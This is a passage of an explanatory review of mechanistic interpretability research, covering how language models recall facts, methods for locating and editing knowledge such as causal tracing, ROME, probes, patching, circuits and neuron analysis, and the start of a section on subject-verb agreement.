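# Mechanistic interpretability of procedures, grammar and common sense in language models

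## How do language models recall facts?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Researchers look for the parts of the network that matter to a behaviour, then change those parts and see what happens. Recalling facts is one of the behaviours they have studied most in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model continues with "Seattle", and researchers now have a fairly detailed account of the steps in between. They know less about how models do other things they have learned, such as adding two numbers, choosing the verb form that goes with a noun, or predicting what happens to a glass that falls on a stone floor. The account of factual recall is the obvious standard to compare explanations of these other abilities against.

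### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, networks that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters that features in much of the early research, splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the prompt enters as seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The model swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

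h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. An attention head moves information only from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "downtown" can draw on the vector at "le", but not the reverse. The MLP, or feed-forward part of the layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are its neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

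In the Space Needle prompt, the model therefore processes "le" without access to the later words "is in downtown", so its computation there cannot depend on which fact is needed to complete the prompt. Any information it computes at "le" can reach "downtown" only through attention.

### The three-step account

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an answer, or attribute (Seattle). The standard account of how a model gets from the subject and relation to the attribute comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

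Recall starts with enrichment, in which the early-layer MLPs add many kinds of information about the subject to the vector at its last token. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into vocabulary words, took the top 50, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rises through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the words include "Marvel", "Avenger", "Stark" and "armor". When they zeroed the MLP outputs over ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%.

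Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final token. To see when, the researchers blocked the final token from attending to chosen positions over a window of layers, a technique they call attention knockout. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the right answer's probability by 35 to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the subject had its largest effect in later layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of multilingual recall, applied the same technique to English and non-English prompts and found a similar pattern in both, with subject and relation information reaching the final token in layers 10 to 20.

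In the last step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers pull the one attribute needed to complete the prompt out of the enriched subject. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the model's answer was the top word in some layer's attention output at the final token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads had to promote it over hundreds of other candidates rather than just copy it. These measurements read intermediate vectors as if they were final ones, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge only approximates their content, especially in early layers.

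### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines which internal states a factual answer depends on. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
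3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer they put the clean vector back and let the computation carry on from there.

Two differences in probability summarise the result:

Total effect: TE = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Indirect effect: IE = P(Seattle, corrupted with one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Suppose the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 10%, and restoring one vector brings it back to 40%. The total effect is 80 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that vector is 30 points. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the answer depends on the model's internal state.

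The total effect averaged 18.6 points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. States near the top of the network at the final token had large indirect effects, as expected, since the output comes from there. Meng and colleagues also found an earlier site, at the subject's last token, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. They then froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state and restored clean vectors again. The lowest layers lost their effect while higher ones kept most of theirs, which suggests that the middle MLPs do essential processing on what they receive. They hypothesised that each of these MLPs takes in a representation of the subject and outputs memorised properties of it, which attention later copies to the final token. They also conjectured that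 any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

### Knowledge neurons and editing

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a stronger form of the idea that MLPs hold facts. They studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks. For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value and added up its influence on the right answer's probability along the way. They then kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero cut the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Pairs of facts with different relations shared almost none of these neurons.

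In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define the "knowledge neuron thesis" as the claim that a model recalls facts through its MLP weights, which work like a key-value memory, so changing those weights should change the facts. They reject the thesis as an oversimplification because they found that the same methods also locate and alter grammar. The two founding studies had different results about depth. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in the top layers, but they looked at the blank, where BERT produces its answer. The early site in GPT-2 XL is at the subject, so the results may describe different stages of the same process.

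If an MLP is such a memory, it should be possible to write a new entry. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues built to test this, treats the second weight matrix W of one middle MLP as a store that turns a key vector into a value vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes as its key k the MLP's neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several preceding texts. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its continuation of "The Space Needle is a" much as before. The new matrix is

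W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys the layer normally receives. Multiplying out gives W′k = v, as intended, and the C term keeps interference with other entries small. On a test set of false facts called CounterFact, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in every case, and in 96.4% of cases under a paraphrase. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the model still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning managed only 40.4% there.

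ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which edits many at once. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, MEMIT can calculate the total change that all the new facts need and spread it over the MLPs in a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the prompt was paraphrased. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it gave the new answer 21% of the time.

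Successful edits are limited evidence about how a model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that edits can work well in layers other than those causal tracing picks out. An edit also may not replace the old fact. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes ROME as inserting "louder facts that drown out the old ones". *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J got steadily worse on neighbouring facts as MEMIT made up to 2,000 edits to it, one after another.

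### What later work has changed

The extraction step is less selective than the three-step account implies. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) measured how much each part of Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, raised or lowered the score of each possible answer to prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read from the subject and promote whatever is associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others read from the relation and promote countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also promote answers of the right type. The model answers "Italy" because these contributions add up in its favour, though most would not produce it alone. Subject heads also promote attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one still promotes "basketball" on "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

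Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied enrichment in *Fact Finding*, where they tried to work out neuron by neuron how Pythia-2.8B links 1,500 athletes to their sports. They found that the first two attention layers gather the parts of a name onto its last token, and that MLPs 2 to 6 turn the result into a representation from which the sport can be read. They could not explain how the MLPs do this lookup. No single neuron or layer held it, and their best guess is that it has little further structure to find. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) distinguishes combining features from recalling a fact, two jobs that may overlap within a single MLP at the token "Jordan".

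Some models retrieve facts later than this. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) found that, for "The capital of France is", attention heads carry "France" itself to the final token, where a deep MLP turns it into "Paris". The paper reports this in models from the smallest GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One head in the smallest GPT-2 could also map countries to capitals by itself, so the two routes probably coexist.

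A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" correctly without recalling the fact, by guessing from the Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts behind the early GPT-2 XL results. They judged that 510 probably allow such shortcuts, while 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. When they separated the cases, true recall showed the mid-layer MLP effect, while guesses and shortcuts depended more on late MLPs at the final token. But ordinary text with no fact to complete also showed the mid-layer effect.

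Work on newer models supports earlier findings about roughly when recall happens, but casts doubt on the idea that facts are always stored in the MLPs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models matched the older pattern, but in Alibaba's Qwen models, and a DeepSeek model derived from one, early attention mattered more than the MLPs. This exception needs testing at larger scale, because the main comparison used 100 prompts per model and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and one of the team's checks failed to show the attention effect.

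Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied two 8-billion-parameter models. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the layer after which the name needed no more processing. They then tested which layers up to that point the model could skip, by feeding those layers the internal vectors for Bill Gates and checking whether the model still answered "German". The models finished processing the name early, after layer 4.6 of 32 on average in LLaMA 3.1 and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3. This nearly always took several layers, often with gaps between them, and in about 80% of cases a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They leave open whether a model ever uses the backup routes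 without intervention, and because they swapped whole layers, their results do not show how much attention contributes.

The components that recall facts also change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the open model OLMo-7B and found that the number of attention heads active on factual prompts grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Many heads changed roles, while the MLPs changed less.

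### Three other kinds of knowledge

Meng, Bau and colleagues noted in 2022 that they had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. So far, factual recall has meant completing a statement about a named subject using what the model's weights store. Three other kinds of knowledge differ from this, at least on the surface.

Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something in steps. For example, a model completing "47 + 38 =" needs a way to combine the two numbers, since it cannot have memorised every possible sum.

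Grammatical knowledge is what a model has learned about which word forms and orders are correct, such as "this student" rather than "this students".

Commonsense knowledge is the unstated, everyday understanding of what is plausible, including how physical objects behave. For example, a wine glass that falls on a stone floor is more likely to break than bounce.

Factual knowledge overlaps with procedures, grammar and common sense. A model may well have memorised "2 + 2 = 4" the same way it memorised where the Space Needle is. Niu and colleagues test "A dentist treats toothaches" as a fact, but it could equally be called common sense. Even the Space Needle prompt draws on more than one kind of knowledge, because English usage already favours a city name after "in downtown".

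### Four tests of "works like factual recall"

1. Where does the causal effect lie, and how deep? For facts there is an early site at the subject's last token, usually within the first third of the layers, and a late one at the final token. A mid-layer MLP peak is weak evidence taken alone, given that Saynova and colleagues found one in text without facts.

2. How do MLPs and attention divide the work? In GPT-style models MLPs dominate at the subject and attention at the final token. Since Qwen models may differ, a fair comparison sets facts beside the other kind of knowledge in the same model.

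3. Is there an enrichment stage and then an extraction stage? With facts, the model loads many attributes onto the subject, most of them irrelevant to the prompt, before later heads pick among them. A process that computes only what the prompt requires would not fit.

4. Does a local edit generalise? A small change to the weights should survive rewording and leave neighbouring cases alone, and its consequences should follow. Facts themselves pass only in part. If an edit moves the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also place his studies in Boston instead of Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite success rates of about 90% for rewordings and 50% for consequences of this sort, and *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) points to earlier findings that models recall edited facts but fail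 to use them in questions that take more than one step.

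## Which methods look for knowledge inside a model, and what can each show?

A model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "is" has somehow treated the subject as singular. A researcher might show that a classifier can detect from the vector at "key" that the subject is singular, that removing a certain attention head makes the model produce the wrong verb, or that a few hundred neurons are enough to determine the verb. These claims differ in strength and need different experiments.

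A component is necessary for a behaviour if the model fails when the component is removed. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour while the rest of the network has no useful information about the case. When two attention heads can each do the same job, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing only one has no effect. Hochman and colleagues found backup layers for factual recall, so recall may often work this way. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs, rather than another that would give the same answers.

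### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To test for grammatical number, they would save one layer's activation vector h at the subject noun in a few thousand sentences, label each noun singular or plural, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b matches the label. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present at that layer in a form that a linear rule can read. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of this work to 2016–2019 and credit it with a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

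But Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding information in a vector does not explain how the model uses it. The model may not use it at all. The vector at "key" has to identify the word, and "key" is singular, so a probe can derive grammatical number from the word's identity even if no later component does. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. One check is to give every word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If this probe does nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. In research on syntax, probe accuracy has failed to predict how well models handle the same constructions.

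### Reading a layer as words

The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into words as if it were the final vector, which requires no training. Geva and colleagues used it this way for facts. If "Seattle" ranks first at layer 30 of 48, the model seems to have the answer by then. In early layers the method often produces gibberish, because a direction in the vector may not mean the same thing there as in the final layer.

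A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, corrects for changes between layers. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They nudge the vector at layer l, measure how the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions move in response, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

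Multiplying an intermediate vector by J(l) before converting it to words gives a list of words the vector tends to make the model output, now or later. The lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its output is still mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that fits separate averages to different clusters of activations and drops the poor ones. This version shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

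Patchscopes uses the model to describe its own internal vectors in words. Researchers copy a vector from one prompt into a placeholder in a second prompt, such as an instruction to repeat or describe a word, and let the model continue the text. This can produce whole phrases, and it can work at layers where the logit lens fails. But the model writes fluent text whatever vector it receives, so part of the description may come from the second prompt or from a plausible guess.

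An accurate reading doesn't show whether the model uses the word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the Jacobian lens paper, compares an unused reading to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test for this, the researchers swapped one readable concept for another inside Claude, replacing "Spanish" with "French" after a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. Claude used the readable concept to name the language and the author, but did not need it to continue the passage.

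They also removed the most active of these readable concepts throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. This kind of lens is therefore probably better for studying procedures than for studying grammar, since a model seems to handle much of grammar in a form that the lens does not show as words.

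### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much the model's performance drops. If the model gets agreement wrong without a certain attention head but still does other things well, the head is necessary for agreement under those conditions. Checking other tasks matters because removing an early layer harms almost everything.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero can be a value the component never produces. Suppose a head adds 5.1 along some direction for singular subjects and 4.9 for plural ones. Only the difference of 0.2 helps with agreement, but later layers were trained with values near 5. Setting the output to zero shifts their input by about 25 times that difference, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to number. Mean ablation instead sets the output to its average of 5, which removes the information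 about number and leaves the rest in place. Zeroing is less of a problem for a neuron whose output is usually close to zero.

Mean ablation can leave information in place, depending on which sentences are averaged. If they all have singular subjects, the average still encodes "singular". With either method, finding no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use a component, because another component may take over.

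### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the same state from another input, rather than removing it. It works best on minimal pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should lead to "are" and "is". Researchers run the model on both, copy one state from the plural run into the singular run, and see how far the output moves towards "are". They usually measure this with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one verb form minus its score for the other.

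Copying a state from a correct run into a run that lacks the information tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a wrong state into a correct run tests whether the right state was necessary. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used on facts, is the first kind of patching, but it removes the information with random noise instead of using a second sentence. A minimal pair has the advantage that both inputs are ordinary text.

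Patching shows only what differs between the two inputs. "The parent" and "The parents" share nearly everything a model needs to produce a verb at all, so the test misses those shared steps. Any state at the final token near the top of the network will carry the answer, so restoring that state doesn't show how the model reached it. Restoring one layer often does little, so researchers commonly restore five or ten adjacent layers together, which makes the location less precise.

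### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

The ROME and MEMIT editing methods take their layers from causal tracing, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is the place where tracing finds it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests this assumption one fact at a time. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each of them through the MLPs. For many facts the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range where these methods edit successfully. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and scored the edit by how much of the possible rise in that answer's probability it achieved:

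Rewrite score = (P(false answer, after) − P(false answer, before)) / (1 − P(false answer, before))

In GPT-J, the strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how easily the fact could be rewritten there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

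There is a possible objection to those figures. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer but the last, so there was not much variation left for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning, and four other editing tasks:

- restoring the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject
- erasing the true answer
- strengthening the true answer
- forcing the true answer out of the noised prompt.

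Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when the model was fine-tuned to give the true answer to a noised prompt, the task most like causal tracing itself, but even then tracing added only about 3 points. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with another method of locating facts.

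The paper's explanation is that layers add to a shared residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have written. In its words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this reading, causal tracing finds where information about a fact sits as the model runs, but it does not show where to intervene, and a successful edit does not confirm that the fact is stored where the edit was made. The tests used short English prompts about named subjects, and the researchers caution that other forms of knowledge may behave differently.

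### Circuits

Patching tests components one at a time or in small groups. Circuit discovery looks for a set of components that can account for the behaviour together. Researchers first score every component by its effect on the output. Patching each one separately would take too long in a large model, so they often estimate the effect from gradients:

Score of component v ≈ (v on input x − v on input x′) × ∂m/∂v

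Here x and x′ are a minimal pair, m is the logit difference, and ∂m/∂v is how fast m changes as v changes. The researchers keep the highest-scoring components, mean-ablate the others, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

Two scores summarise the outcome. In the version that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use, they are

Faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

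Completeness = (m(everything except the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all the candidate components are ablated. Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, the ablated one by 0, and the circuit alone by 3.6. Its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model still favours the right verb by 0.4 without the circuit, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. The first score is a test of sufficiency. The second, which confusingly is better when lower, checks whether anything outside the circuit could do the job.

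Arora and colleagues looked for circuits made of individual MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They studied subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, with openings ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". They used 300 minimal pairs of each kind to find the circuit and 40 new ones to evaluate it. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

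This is strong evidence that the neurons control the choice between two verb forms in sentences built from those templates, but weaker evidence about how they do it. The circuit leaves out attention, which keeps working normally and carries information from the subject to the verb. The connections are also much less compact than the neurons. When the team also pruned connections, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, it needed roughly 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. Faithfulness is an average, so a circuit can score high and still fail on individual sentences.

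### Distributed alignment search

Finding a circuit may identify the right parts of a model without showing what they represent. Distributed alignment search tests a proposed explanation, such as that the model stores a "subject number" variable and later uses it to choose the verb. Because this information might lie along a direction that spans many neurons, the method learns a rotation of the residual stream to find a few dimensions that behave like the variable. Researchers then copy only the values of those dimensions from a run on "The parents" into a run on "The parent". If the model switches to "are", and the method also works on many new pairs while everything else about the sentence stays the same, those dimensions act as proposed.

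The learned dimensions, unlike those found by a probe, have to change what the model does, so a positive result supports a claim about a variable as well as a location. But because training selects for dimensions that change the output, it may find some that can push the model towards "are" although the model does not normally use them for that. A flexible enough search can also fit a wrong explanation. The result is more convincing if it carries over to new types of sentence and if the same search fails on a model with random weights.

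### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

All of these experiments intervene on some unit of the model. For several years, many researchers avoided using neurons because a single neuron often responds to apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent them with overlapping combinations of neurons.

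A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f and then rebuilds x from them:

f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

W and the two b terms are learned, and the function g and the training together keep most features at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. This gives them candidate concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. To show that the model computes with those concepts, researchers also need to change the feature and check that the output changes accordingly. The reconstruction is imperfect, and the features do not explain the part it misses. One concept may split into several features, or a general feature may fail to activate on cases where a more specific one activates instead. Labels can also be wrong, since a feature that seems to mark reasoning may just respond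 to words that often come with it.

Attribution graphs use such features to explain a single answer. Researchers build a replacement model, in which sparse features replace the MLPs and the attention patterns stay fixed at their values for one prompt. The influence of each feature on later ones is then a simple sum, so researchers can draw the path from the input to the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so they have to test its main steps in the original. Each graph covers only one prompt and usually needs a lot of pruning and grouping by hand.

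### The return to individual neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are easier to understand than this history suggests. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the earlier trouble to comparisons that used the MLP's output, after its second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better scoring method, neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

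They also traced how the chat version of the same model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' labels. They did not interpret the other 234 neurons.

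In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Apparent mixtures often turn out to have grown from one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

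The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given just a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

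*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the loss test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These counts are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for agreement, because that circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb, while the loss test covers everything a model needs to predict ordinary text. They suggest that even if the individual parts are readable, the full explanation may be too long for anyone to read.

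*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, has the most bearing on factual recall. It examines both what makes each neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on an unrelated prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, which generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This supports the later view that factual recall is distributed, and makes recall less mysterious than it seemed when Nanda and colleagues could not explain the lookup neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons'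 contributions with the Jacobian lens, so their evidence is best for contributions that correspond to words. A neuron that helps to keep track of sentence structure may not make contributions of that kind.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

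### Less emphasis on complete explanations

While researchers were returning to neurons, the largest interpretability teams were moving away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes what models are thinking at other levels of abstraction. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers learn less from reading their text. The team also needs to investigate why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

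The companies with the strongest models will probably do fewer detailed circuit studies of grammar and common sense. Hidden reasoning steps should get more attention because they matter directly for monitoring.

### What is harder outside factual recall?

Factual recall suits these methods unusually well. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" has a subject at a known position and one right answer, so researchers know where to add noise and which word's probability to measure.

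Other kinds of knowledge often lack a single subject token. In "47 + 38 =", both numbers and the plus sign matter. If noise on "47" destroys the answer, that shows only that the model needs 47, which was already clear. In a description of a glass falling on a stone floor, the relevant information is spread across the words for the glass, the fall and the floor, and the model may not combine it at any one of them.

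Several answers may also be right, since the glass could break, shatter or smash. A model that shifts probability from "break" to "shatter" has not lost any common sense, but a measure that tracks only "break" would show a loss. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable words helps, if researchers can list them.

A rule of grammar has no target word. English agreement applies to "is", "likes", "has" and thousands of other verbs, so restoring the probability of "is" in one sentence shows only that the model has recovered one application of the rule. A claim about the rule itself requires evidence that the same components work for new verbs, new nouns and longer sentences. For the same reason, a grammar rule has no obvious equivalent of a ROME edit, which ties one new value to one subject.

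Minimal pairs avoid some of this, and they are the main reason agreement is the best-studied case outside facts. Changing "parent" to "parents" alters one grammatical property and reverses the preferred verb. Where no such pair exists, Arora and colleagues show that researchers can score neurons from single inputs, using zero activity as the baseline, and track the model's five highest-scoring next words instead of one contrast. This lets them study more tasks, but it also picks up neurons that help produce any answer at all. Common-sense pairs are harder to control. Replacing "stone floor" with "pillow" changes whether the glass should break, but also the setting and the words likely to follow, and a patching effect could come from any of these.

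## How does a model make a verb agree with its subject?

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. Researchers have long used sentences like this to test whether language models have learned grammar. The noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that matched each verb to the most recent noun would continue with "is". Researchers call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. To continue with "are", a model has to link the verb to the earlier noun, "keys".

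At "keys", the model has to detect that the subject is plural. It then has to use attention to move this information to "cabinet", where it predicts the next word. Finally, it has to make plural verbs such as "are", "were" and "have" more likely than their singular forms. In factual recall, the model also processes information at the subject, moves it by attention and produces an answer at the final token. But agreement needs only one of two values from the subject, singular or plural, while a fact can be any of hundreds of attributes.

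### From LSTMs to GPT-2

Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and keep a running memory. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found individual units in LSTMs that track grammatical number, and signs of separate mechanisms for short- and long-distance agreement. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) looked for something similar in transformers, mainly GPT-2.

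They generated 300 openings for each of six kinds of sentence. In some, the verb directly follows its subject ("The athlete confuses"). In others, adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause come in between ("The mother behind the cars approves"). For one neuron at a time, they substituted the activation it would have if the subject had the opposite number, and measured how far the model's preference shifted:

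y = P(wrong verb) / P(right verb)

Effect of a neuron = y(with that neuron's value swapped) / y(normally) − 1

In GPT-2, when the subject and verb are adjacent, the effect of the most influential neurons keeps rising towards the top layers. When anything separates them, even a single adverb, the effect peaks in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then falls to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms. They found the same two patterns in Transformer-XL, but only one in XLNet, which learns from text in many different word orders.

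A simpler explanation may be that one mechanism produces both patterns and skips a step when the subject and verb are adjacent. In "The athlete", GPT-2 predicts the verb at the subject's position, so late neurons there can influence the verb directly. When another word comes in between, attention has to move the subject's number to the prediction position before the last layers. This explanation would also fit XLNet, which predicts a missing word at that word's own position, so its subject is never at the prediction position.

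Finlayson and colleagues found that sentences with similar structures share more of their most influential neurons. They did not get consistent results for attention heads, so their study does not show what carries grammatical number from the subject to the verb.

### Features that mark the plural

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced agreement in more detail in the small open model Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. They describe two routes for "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb such as "does". In the first, features detect that "athlete" is singular and promote matching verbs. The second also begins with features that detect the singular noun, but features that detect the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases then help move this information to the end of the clause, just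 before the verb.

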